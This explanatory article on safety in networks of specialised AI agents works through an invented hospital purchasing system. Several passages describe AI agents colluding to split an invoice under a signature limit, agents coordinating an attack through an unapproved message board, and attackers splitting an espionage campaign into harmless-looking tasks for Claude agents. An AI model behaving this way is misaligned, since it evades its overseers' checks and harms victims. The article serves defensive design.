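# Networks of Specialised AI Agents with Limited Communication: Safe Design and Failure Modes

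## What a network of specialised AI agents is

A network of specialised AI agents is a group of AI systems that work in a shared environment and send each other messages. Each agent has its own skills, data and permissions. Computer scientists have built groups of communicating programs for decades. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes KQML, a language from the early 1990s that gave software agents a common set of operations, such as "ask" and "tell", for exchanging knowledge. Today's agents run on language models, which are programs that read and write text, so they can write to each other in ordinary prose. This makes them far more flexible than the older programs but also much harder to check.

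Some of these networks allow only small messages. The limit may result from cost or a lack of time, or designers may impose it deliberately to reduce how much an agent can leak. It is less clear whether the limit makes the network safer overall, because it also restricts warnings and corrections.

### Agents, links and permissions

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. A program that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into actions.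 For example, when the model writes a request for a database lookup, the harness runs the lookup and adds the answer to the model's next input. Many copies of one design can run at once, and each copy has its own record of the task and behaves as a separate agent.

The example here is an invented hospital whose purchasing department runs four agents. An intake agent reads mail from suppliers, a stock agent reads the inventory, and a finance agent can pay suppliers up to £5,000 per payment. A member of staff must sign for anything larger. The fourth agent, a coordinator, assigns work to the others and collects their results. It has no direct access to the mail, the inventory or the bank account.

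A link is a channel the designers provide for messages from one agent to another. The hospital has six links, one from the coordinator to each of the three specialists and one back from each. The topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. The hospital's topology is a star, so the intake agent can write to the finance agent only through the coordinator. If every agent could write to every other, there would be 4 × 3 = 12 links.

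Reid and colleagues use "link" more broadly, for anything through which one agent affects another, including a shared file. The narrower sense is useful because agents sometimes pass messages through things that nobody provided for that purpose. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

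Bandwidth is the most information a link can carry, per message or per unit of time. Engineers measure it in bits or in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The hospital's designers cap each message at 64 tokens, or about 45 to 50 English words. A supplier's email of 1,600 tokens therefore reaches the coordinator as a summary of at most 4% of its length. The summary might read, "Halden Medical offers nitrile gloves, size M, 40 at £46, total £1,840, reply by 14 March." According to a later line in the email, one unit is a carton of ten boxes. Only the intake agent has that line, so it is now private information, a fact that one agent holds and the others cannot see directly.

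Finally, a permission is a right to read a resource or perform an action, and software outside the model enforces it. If the finance agent's instructions tell it never to pay more than £5,000, it may still try, but the attempt will fail if the payment system rejects larger payments without a signature. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates two sets of rules that a deployment needs. The permission policy sets out which agents may use which tools and resources, and the information-flow policy covers what they may tell each other. An agent can obey the first and still break the second, for example if the hospital's intake agent reads a supplier's bank details, which it is allowed to do, and then passes them to the stock agent, which it is not.

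### The formal description

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent system as four parts, S = (A, E, C, Ω), each of which corresponds to something in a working deployment.

| Part | In a deployment | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A, the agents | Running copies of language models, each with tools and a memory | Intake, stock, finance and coordinator |
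| E, the environment | The software and data that the agents act on | Mail server, inventory database, payment system |
| C, the communication topology | The list of who can send messages to whom | Each specialist to and from the coordinator |
| Ω, the orchestration policy | The rules for combining results, overruling an agent and stopping | The coordinator matches offers to shortages, then requests payment |

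With one agent in A, the system is a single-agent system; with more than one, it is a multi-agent system. Each agent in turn has a language model that does the reasoning, a set of tool calls it can make, an internal memory, and a decision function π that picks the next action from the history so far. One step of its work looks like this:

α(t) = π(h(t)), o(t) = E(α(t)), h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (α(t), o(t))

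For example, the stock agent's history h starts with the task, "check gloves, size M". The function π picks an action α, here a database query, and the environment E returns an observation o, perhaps "12 boxes". The harness appends the action and observation to the history (the ⊕ sign), and the next step begins. Once the history outgrows the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, part of it drops out.

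The formula contains only one agent's history, so anything the finance agent gets from the stock agent's work has to arrive in a message or through the shared environment. A single agent has all earlier steps in one record, whereas a group must compress its knowledge into messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss an unavoidable "coordination tax". A designer who caps messages at 64 tokens deliberately increases this loss.

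They compare four multi-agent topologies. In an independent system, the agents work separately and a final step only joins their outputs. A centralised system routes everything through a coordinator, as the hospital does. In a decentralised system, all agents can message each other, and a hybrid system has a central coordinator plus some direct links between specialists. They also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. In a centralised system, the coordinator directs the work by dividing up the task and monitoring progress. In a decentralised system, the agents coordinate through the same rounds of debate in which they exchange facts.

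The description leaves some gaps for judging safety. C records which links exist but not how much each can carry, so the hospital's network has the same C with or without the 64-token cap. The description covers permissions only indirectly, through the tool calls open to each agent. Liu and colleagues' own formal definition suits a safety review better because it lists the permission policy and the information-flow policy as separate parts.

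### How large these networks are

The largest well-documented case is in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which reports that a group of about 10,000 agents running at the same time settled a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow on 5 September 2026, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents could communicate only within their own group. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. The agents probably never shared most of their reasoning, even without a cap like the hospital's. In the same effort, a group of nearly 100 agents proved a result about a related set of equations in about 50 hours.

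These groups were enormous but not very specialised, since all the agents ran on the same internal model and worked on versions of the same mathematics. Ordinary businesses are much further behind. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, including insurers, online marketplaces and financial companies, and found that few connected their agents by design. Coding tools were the main exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. When a customer-service system passed a query from one agent to a specialist, it typically handed over the whole original context, and often only one agent was active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The hospital's network, with its four separate sets of permissions and very short messages, is ahead of common practice, so there is little direct experience with networks of its kind.

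### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate and by how far their objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to act together to achieve it. Suppose the stock agent reports "gloves, size M: 40 short", counting in boxes, and the intake agent has reported an offer of 40, counting in cartons of ten. The coordinator matches 40 with 40, the finance agent pays £1,840, and the hospital receives 400 boxes. All four agents had the same goal, and both numbers were correct in their original records. The error occurred because the stock and intake agents, with 64 tokens each, left out the units.

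Conflict, as Hammond and colleagues define it, requires objectives that differ but overlap. It covers any outcome where at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off, including many that nobody would call a fight. Suppose the hospital scores the stock agent on avoiding shortages and the finance agent on keeping monthly spending down. Only the stock agent can see how fast the wards use gloves, and it asks for 60 boxes when 40 would do. The finance agent has a record of inflated requests, so it delays every order until the end of the month. By then the gloves have run out and the hospital pays extra for express delivery. Both agents score worse than they would have if the stock agent had asked for 40 boxes and the finance agent had paid promptly.

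An obvious remedy for a single owner is to give all the agents the same score. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems can take on exactly the same goal much more easily than people can. (The remedy is not available when the agents belong to different organisations, as they would if the supplier used its own sales agent.) But a shared score can make the third failure possible. Suppose the hospital now scores all the agents on invoices cleared per day, and a staff signature takes two days. The intake agent receives an invoice for £8,200 and reports it as two requests of £4,100, and the coordinator forwards both. Although the requests carry the same invoice number, the finance agent pays both without a staff signature because neither exceeds £5,000.

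This is collusion, meaning that agents cooperate in ways their designers, or the people affected, did not want. The hospital had counted on the finance agent to check the others. Collusion does not require a plot. Hammond and colleagues point out that intent can be hard to ascribe to AI systems, and that agents may learn to collude without any developer intending it, because colluding benefits them.

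Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion could get worse with more capable agents, because these problems come from the agents' objectives. The forecast for miscoordination is less reassuring for networks with limited communication, because it assumes that agents can use their growing skill at communicating. Hammond and colleagues direct research on coordination towards cases where agents can't, for reasons such as privacy or lack of time, and a cap on messages creates such a case. Miscoordination, conflict and collusion also don't cover every failure. An agent may be incompetent, or an outsider may trick it with a hostile email, and then its objectives hardly matter.

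### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

The hospital's agents could all pass when tested one at a time. The finance agent refuses every unsigned payment above £5,000, the stock agent counts correctly, and the intake agent's summaries contain no false statements. The hospital can still end up with 400 boxes of gloves and an unsigned payment of £8,200, because the incoming messages are no longer written by a tester but by other agents with their own gaps and incentives. Safety is in this respect a group-level property, meaning that it belongs to the whole network and may differ from the properties of its members.

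In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which a driver yields to an emergency vehicle by moving right, and another on Indian rules, under which the driver moves left. Either rule works if all drivers follow it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for the same kind of model without this training. The researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules and the models are old (versions of GPT-3.5), so the result is weak evidence of how often real networks fail. But it shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sound rule.

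*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. Researchers have proved for some formal models that a system made of safe components can be unsafe.

Liu and colleagues tested agents on more realistic work, using a benchmark of 210 tasks from eight fields, including healthcare and finance, with no malicious requests. They compared single agents with teams and scored how well each kept to its limits, where 1 means no violations. The score for tool use fell from 0.91 with a single agent to 0.64 with a team, and the score for access to files and records fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Part of the drop may come from teams' longer runs, since violations rose with the number of actions. The single agent also did the whole job, which differs from testing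 each team member separately. Still, a good single-agent score evidently did not carry over to teams.

The teams scored 0.84 for sending messages only to permitted agents and 0.58 for including only permitted information in them. Liu and colleagues could not calculate these two scores for the single agents, because an agent working alone has no other agents to message.

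## Deciding whether to split the work

When several agents share a task, each works from less information than a single agent could have had. There is a mathematical argument against splitting work this way, but in some experiments it helps. Whether splitting helps depends mostly on how much information one agent can actually use and how much of that information fits into a message.

### The argument for a single agent

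Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer to a task, C all the available information that bears on it, and M a message that an agent computes from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. According to the data processing inequality,

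I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

so a message cannot contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. Suppose an agent at the hospital reads only the 64-token summary of a supplier's email and picks the right quantity 90% of the time. An agent with the whole email could write the same summary, ignore everything else and apply the same rule, so the best it can do is at least 90%. The inequality does not give the size of the loss, which is zero if the summary happens to include everything relevant.

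Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several linked facts. They compared one agent with five multi-agent designs and gave each the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two versions of Gemini 2.5. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered an average of 41.8% of questions correctly, compared with 37.9% for a chain of agents that passed messages forward and 38.8% for agents that debated. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the debating agents 42.0%. The conditions suited the single agent because the questions fit easily into one context and every agent was allowed to see all the facts.

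### When one agent cannot use everything

The argument assumes that one agent can hold and use all of C, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization".

The first half of the assumption fails on long tasks. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one benchmark. When part of a record that long drops out of the context window, a single agent loses information much as a network does.

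Even a record that fits may be hard to use. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. Tran and Kiela found that damage to the input can reverse their main result. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the chain of agents was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not put the chain ahead, so a long input alone may not justify a network.

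There is also evidence that shortening the record can do harm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents on tasks with up to 32 dependent steps, using normal, padded and shortened records. As the number of steps grew, success fell about as fast with padded records as with normal ones, and faster with shortened ones. A designer who splits a task mainly to keep each record short should therefore check that long records are the problem.

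The assumption fails completely when no agent is allowed to hold all of C. If the supplier uses its own sales agent, the hospital's records will never include the lowest price the supplier would accept. The hospital may also decide, as a safety measure, that an agent that reads outside mail must not control payments. In such cases, the choice is between a short message and no information. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) draws a related distinction between a critic that rereads the same records and a specialist that retrieves a missing one. The critic may spot an error but adds no new evidence. Retrieving a missing record does add evidence, but it favours a network only if a single agent could not have retrieved that record itself.

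### What a limited message gains and loses

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, consider the possible benefit of a short message as well as its drawbacks. They first prove that with unlimited bandwidth a network can imitate any single agent. The first agent works for a while, then sends its entire record to the second, which runs the same model and continues from there. If the single agent and the network divide the task in the same way, any difference between them must come from what the messages leave out.

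Yu and colleagues write M for the sender's full record (C in the earlier argument) and m for the handoff message. They score a message by I(M;m) − βI(m;Y|X), where X is the receiving agent's own instructions, Y is the result it should produce, and a lower score is better. The first term is a charge for every bit passed on, and the second is a credit for bits that help the receiver. A single agent corresponds to m = M, since it keeps the whole record. Subtracting the network's score from the single agent's gives the gain from splitting:

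gain = H(M|m) − βΔ

H(M|m) is the amount of information, in bits, that is in the record but not in the message. Δ is the part of this loss that matters to the receiver, and β is the weight given to that part.

Suppose a supplier's email answers twelve independent yes-or-no questions, each worth one bit, and four matter for the order. A message with exactly those four answers leaves out eight bits and loses nothing useful, so the gain is 8. If the message also omits one of the four, whether a unit is a box or a carton, it leaves out nine bits, one of them useful, and the gain is 9 − β. That is 6 if β is 3, but −3 if β is 12. The formula counts bits and ignores how serious a mistake would be, though the missing bit here determines whether the order is for 40 boxes of gloves or 400.

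Yu and colleagues interpret β as the capability of the receiving model. A shorter record helps a weak model more because clutter easily distracts it, while a strong model can pick out what it needs, so omissions hurt its performance more. However, they did not measure β, and they used the structure of each task to judge how long an adequate message would have to be, so the formula is better at explaining results than at predicting them.

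The experiments compared a network with a single agent that followed the same list of subtasks but kept its full record. The table gives the change in score from using the network. For success rates, 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | An object's place and state | +0.194 | +0.157 | +0.023 |
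| WideSearch (filling in tables) | Almost nothing | +0.079 | +0.063 | +0.028 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | Mostly local details | +0.011 | +0.183 | +0.028 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Product details and search history | +0.080 | +0.086 | −0.003 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | The whole itinerary | +0.017 | +0.161 | −0.233 |
| WorkBench (office software) | Exact IDs, times and addresses | −0.005 | −0.086 | −0.014 |

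The network did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons and worse in 5. It helped in every comparison where a short message was enough, but in none on WorkBench. With the strongest model, it did worse on all three tasks that required detailed messages. When Yu and colleagues deliberately removed necessary facts from messages, the strongest model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 89.5% to 84.3%.

However, the +0.023 in the table is a gain only over an agent that had to follow a plan it did not make. An ordinary single agent that planned for itself reached 90.3% on ALFWorld with the strongest model, slightly more than the network's 89.5%.

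A message may contain enough information for the next agent but leave out something a later agent needs. The hospital's coordinator can match an offer to a shortage without the invoice number. But if the coordinator doesn't pass the number on, the finance agent cannot tell that two requests for £4,100 belong to the same invoice.

### How long a task has to be

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn the same trade-off into a number that a designer can calculate. In their model, a task is a chain of L steps. A single agent's record grows by k tokens per step, and its risk of failure grows with the record. A fresh agent starts from a summary of s tokens and avoids most of this risk, but each handoff adds a loss h. Anchan and Sen measure losses as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that losses from successive steps add up. If the loss rises by λ for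 each token in the record, a chain of fresh agents that do one step each first beats the single agent at

L* = ⌊2(h + λs) / (λk)⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the hospital checks a month's purchases, one after another, against a running budget. Each purchase adds 1,600 tokens, and each handoff message has 64. With λ = 0.000005, the value in Anchan and Sen's illustration, and h = 0.05, or roughly a 5% extra chance of failure per handoff, 2(0.05 + 0.00032)/0.008 = 12.6, so L* is 13. The chain therefore does better than one agent on lists of 13 or more purchases. If 64 tokens are too few and h is actually 0.2, L* rises to 51.

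Handing off after every purchase is usually wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/λk), or 3.5 purchases when h = 0.05 and 7 when h = 0.2.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a ledger-reconciliation task. From separate measurements of the two losses, they predicted that a network of agents with five steps each would start to win at a depth of 10 steps. The network won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They used one model and one task and ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the crossover itself.

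The model also implies that a single agent that clears its record between independent parts of a task gets the same benefit as a team. A fair comparison between networks and single agents should include this option.

### Gains and losses across tasks

Kim and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, running 260 combinations of model, task and topology on six benchmarks. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the computing budgets. The nine models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5.

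Averaged over models, the largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%, on financial analysis, where a centralised team raised the score from 0.349 to 0.631. The largest loss was 70.0%, on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where independent agents scored 0.170 and a single agent scored 0.568. The average change over all tasks and topologies was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues' records of the runs show why the two tasks differ so much. In the financial task, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one by one and covered them less thoroughly. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The multi-agent team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although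 every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is little room left to improve and coordination still adds overhead. On two of the benchmarks, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, but it has exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Single agents already averaged 62.9% on WorkBench, and a decentralised team still raised this to 66.4%, while a centralised team did worse than single agents on a benchmark of command-line work where single agents averaged only 34.4%. The threshold is also uncertain because it is the ratio of two fitted coefficients, and the numerator (0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155) may well be zero.

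The full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores on data held out from the fitting (R² = 0.373). It is better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. The AI models tested are now old, so the individual percentages are dated. If the threshold holds for newer models, splitting the work will help on fewer of these benchmarks as single agents improve.

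### More agents or just more attempts

A network usually calls its model many more times than a single agent does, and extra attempts can raise accuracy even if the messages between agents are useless. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. Networks had beaten a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the network was compared with a single model that produced several independent answers, typically combined by a vote. The audit also covered 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues with matched limits on the number of iterations, in which centralised teams led in 5 and scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often networks fail in general.

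*PACE* also proves that messages add no information about the answer when all agents see the same evidence. The messages may still prompt useful thinking, but a single agent can also use tokens to think. A network is more likely to have a real advantage if its agents hold different evidence, if it can check answers with an outside tool, or if its models make different mistakes.

Giving agents different evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer either, because they have to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents some common facts that pointed to a wrong answer and some private facts that pointed to the right one. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, debating agents were right 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups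 of four agents running Claude Mythos 5 scored about 85% on a similar test, while groups running other Claude models scored 17% to 36%.

The number of pieces the work is split into also matters. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied a task similar to the hospital's paperwork, working out the tax on cross-border sales. Santos kept the model, tools and checks the same and varied how five subtasks were assigned to workers. Accuracy was 72% with one worker, 83% in both intermediate arrangements and 77% with five workers. The single worker tended to make mistakes early, when deciding which country's rules applied, while the five narrow workers tended to make them in the final decision, which depended on all the others. The study used only 40 cases, so the evidence favouring the intermediate arrangements is weak. A separate single agent with a matched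 token budget scored 6.5 points below the best arrangement, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Searching for flaws and building a game

In August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments with much larger groups. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and the agents could coordinate on a shared forum and review each other's findings. For comparison, the researchers assigned parts of the code to agents that worked independently.

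With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). But roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look, and within those directories Anthropic judged that both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the coordinated agents' advantage therefore seems to come from their freedom to search elsewhere. They also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

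An agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another agent's search, but in software development one agent's mistakes can harm the others' work. In the other experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. It made little difference whether the agents organised themselves, had prescribed roles or took orders from a "CEO" agent.

The models differed in how they combined their work. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. Anthropic did not report how an agent working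 alone did at the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether using a team was worthwhile.

Dependencies of this kind are easy to overlook in a plan. *SquidAgent* (2026) attributes the disappointing speed of parallel agents partly to shared choices, such as naming and formatting, that never appear in the list of subtasks. A single agent makes these choices as it works. At the hospital, one such choice is whether to count gloves in boxes or cartons.

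### A decision procedure

A designer can put these results to use in five steps.

1. List the facts, tools and permissions the task needs, and mark any that one agent may not hold together. These restrictions settle some boundaries regardless of performance.
2. Where the restrictions allow it, build a single agent and measure it on past cases. Let it start a fresh record for each independent case. Treat a success rate well above 45% as a warning that more agents may not help.
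3. For every optional boundary, write down what the receiving agent and all later agents need from the sender. If this doesn't fit in the message, move the boundary or keep the work together.
4. Measure the handoff loss by running the receiving agent on the same cases twice, once from the message and once from the full record.
5. Compare the whole network with the single agent at equal token cost, and let the single agent spend any spare tokens on extra attempts. Keep an optional boundary only if the network wins.

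The hospital's purchases are mostly independent, and one agent could easily hold the email, stock level and payment details for each. Suppose a trial version of that agent gets 88 of 100 past orders right and the network gets 84 of another 100. The 4-point gap is smaller than its standard error of 4.9 points, and the hospital would need nearly 600 orders per system to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. These results give the hospital no performance reason to use four agents. It may still want to keep the agent that reads outside mail away from the payment system, but that isn't a reason to make the stock agent and the coordinator separate agents.

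## Dividing abilities and permissions

Security engineers have long used two rules, least privilege and separation of duties, to separate functions like the hospital's mail and its payments. Both rules also apply to AI agents, but a network that follows them can still allow fraud, because several agents may together reach an outcome that none of them can reach alone.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

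Least privilege means that each agent gets only the permissions its own task requires. The stock agent has to read the inventory, so it gets that permission and no access to mail or money. This limits the damage when one agent fails. If an attacker uses a hostile email to take over the intake agent, they gain that agent's permissions, which don't include paying anyone.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive transaction so that nobody can complete it alone. Many companies have one employee approve an invoice and another release the money, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The hospital copies this arrangement by having the coordinator request payments and the finance agent make them.

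Dividing a task between two employees helps prevent fraud because the second can look at the papers, ask questions and refuse. A second agent may carry out any request that arrives in the right format, particularly if the request is a 64-token message with nothing suspicious in it. If it does, a fraudster can succeed without an accomplice, even though every agent is working as intended.

### Safe agents in an unsafe network

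*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem. In its framework, an ability is anything an agent can do or find out. An agent gets abilities from its permissions, skills and data. Some abilities together yield new ones, according to rules of the form S → T, which mean that whoever has everything in S can get everything in T. The closure of a set of abilities A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F.

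According to the theorem, two sets of abilities A and B can both be safe although their union is not:

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅ and cl(B) ∩ F = ∅, but cl(A ∪ B) ∩ F ≠ ∅

The proof is a counterexample with three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → f, where f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ cannot apply the rule, and neither can an agent with only u₂. Together they have both inputs, so they can reach f.

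The failure can occur only if some rule has at least two inputs. If every rule had only one, any outcome would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting ability, and the agent with that ability could reach the outcome alone, so checking the agents one at a time would be enough.

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that security researchers have studied the combination of privileges for decades. The theorem matters in practice because it shows that checking agents separately, however carefully, cannot rule out a dangerous combination. A single agent with all the abilities in A and B could also reach everything in cl(A ∪ B), so the theorem is not an argument for using one. Splitting the work between agents adds nothing to what is reachable, and it creates boundaries where designers can put a check.

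Rules with several inputs are common. Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found at least one such dependency in 42.6% of them. Most of this evidence comes from an automatic method that human annotators checked on only a tenth of the records. The dependencies were also ordinary, like a travel itinerary that requires both a flight and a hotel booking. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often agents' abilities combine into something dangerous.

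### A reachability check

The theorem leads to a procedure that a designer can follow before switching a network on.

1. List what each agent can do or find out, including anything an outsider could get it to do.
2. List the combinations that yield something new, and write each one as a rule.
3. List the outcomes that must never happen without a person's approval.
4. Pool the abilities of all the agents, apply every rule whose inputs are present, and repeat until nothing new appears.
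5. Wherever a forbidden outcome appears, remove a permission it depends on or make a person's approval an extra input. Then run the check again, and make sure the network can still do its work.

A computer can do step 4 almost instantly. Spera's algorithm counts the missing inputs for each rule, lowers the count whenever one becomes available, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With n abilities and m rules of up to k inputs each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. A network with 1,000 abilities and 5,000 rules of five inputs needs roughly 26,000 operations, which take much less time than writing the rules.

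Suppose the hospital wants to prevent fraudulent payments. To save typing, it has also let the intake agent update suppliers' records, including phone numbers and bank details. The payment system releases up to £5,000 without a signature if the supplier has a bank account on record and the payment matches an approved order. The system approves an order if the stock agent has reported a shortage and the coordinator has requested the goods.

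| Agent | Starting abilities |
|---|---|
| Intake | m, read suppliers' mail; u, update suppliers' records |
| Stock | s, report a shortage |
| Coordinator | c, request an order |
| Finance | p, pay up to £5,000 |

Three rules are relevant:

- {m, u} → a, a bank account from an email is on a supplier's record
- {s, c} → o, there is an approved order
- {a, o, p} → f, money goes to an outsider's account without a signature

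The pooled abilities are m, u, s, c and p. The first round of the check adds a and o, and the second adds f, so the fraud is possible.

For example, a fraudster might write to the hospital posing as Halden Medical, a supplier, and announce a new bank account. The intake agent updates the supplier's record. The stock agent correctly reports that gloves are short, the coordinator requests an order, and the finance agent pays £1,840 to the fraudster. No agent has exceeded its permissions or colluded with another. The 64-token cap doesn't prevent the fraud, because the finance agent reads the account number from the supplier's record instead of receiving it over a link.

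Testing smaller groups would not have revealed the problem. Four agents can form 14 smaller groups (four single agents, six pairs and four groups of three). All 14 are safe, because the fraud requires all five starting abilities and each agent has at least one of them. Spera calls a set of abilities like these five a minimal unsafe set, meaning that it becomes safe if any single ability is removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled abilities include at least one minimal unsafe set.

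Removing any of the five abilities would therefore stop the fraud, but some removals would burden the hospital more than others. Suppose that each month the hospital makes 400 payments and 66 changes to suppliers' records, including 6 changes of bank account.

| Change to the network | Work for staff each month |
|---|---|
| The intake agent can no longer update records | Enter 66 changes |
| A person confirms new bank details by phone | Make 6 calls |
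| A person signs for every payment | Check and sign 400 payments |
| The finance agent can no longer pay | Make 400 payments |

The easiest option is to confirm new bank details by phone. This changes the first rule to {m, u, h} → a, where h is the confirmation, and no agent has h. The software that stores the records has to enforce this rule, because an instruction to the intake agent would not strictly be a permission.

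Running the check again reveals a gap. The intake agent can also change phone numbers, so a fraudster could send a new number and then, a week later, the new bank details. The hospital would then call the fraudster, who would confirm the change. Written as a rule, this is {m, u} → h, which makes f reachable again. The hospital can close the gap by having staff take the phone number from the signed contract, which no agent can edit.

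### Limits of the check

The result is only as good as the list of rules. A language model has many skills that nobody has listed, and an agent with a general-purpose tool such as a command line can do far more than its job description covers. Working backwards from each forbidden outcome to the conditions it requires helps, but doesn't guarantee a complete list.

In Spera's model, an ability stays available once an agent has it, and using it twice is the same as using it once. The check would therefore miss the £8,200 invoice that the agents paid as two requests of £4,100, unless the designers had included a rule that counts two small payments as a large one. It is better to apply the £5,000 limit to the total paid on each invoice number.

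The check can also raise false alarms because it assumes that agents pool their abilities perfectly. The hospital's agents can exchange only short messages, which may not hold enough information for some combinations. But designers should be slow to dismiss an alarm just because messages are short. A British sort code and account number together have 14 digits, or at most 47 bits, and easily fit into one message. It is safer to ignore a combination only when no path connects the agents through links or shared resources.

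In this model, taking an ability away can never make a group less safe. That is a formal argument for least privilege, but the model doesn't account for abilities that prevent harm. If the stock agent can see incoming orders, it can object that the hospital already has plenty of gloves. A designer who removes that permission because the agent doesn't strictly need it also removes a safeguard, and the check won't show the loss.

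### Harm divided into harmless-looking parts

Attackers can also divide the work themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

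The attackers' software divided the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the agents did not see the overall purpose. This differs from the hospital fraud, where permissions separated the agents. The Claude agents ran on a model that could do many of the steps, but each lacked the information that might have made it refuse.

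A cap on messages can also keep an honest agent from noticing harm. For the same reason, human approval is a weak safeguard if the person sees only the last message. Whoever approves a large payment at the hospital should see the supplier's email, any recent change to the supplier's record and the order together.

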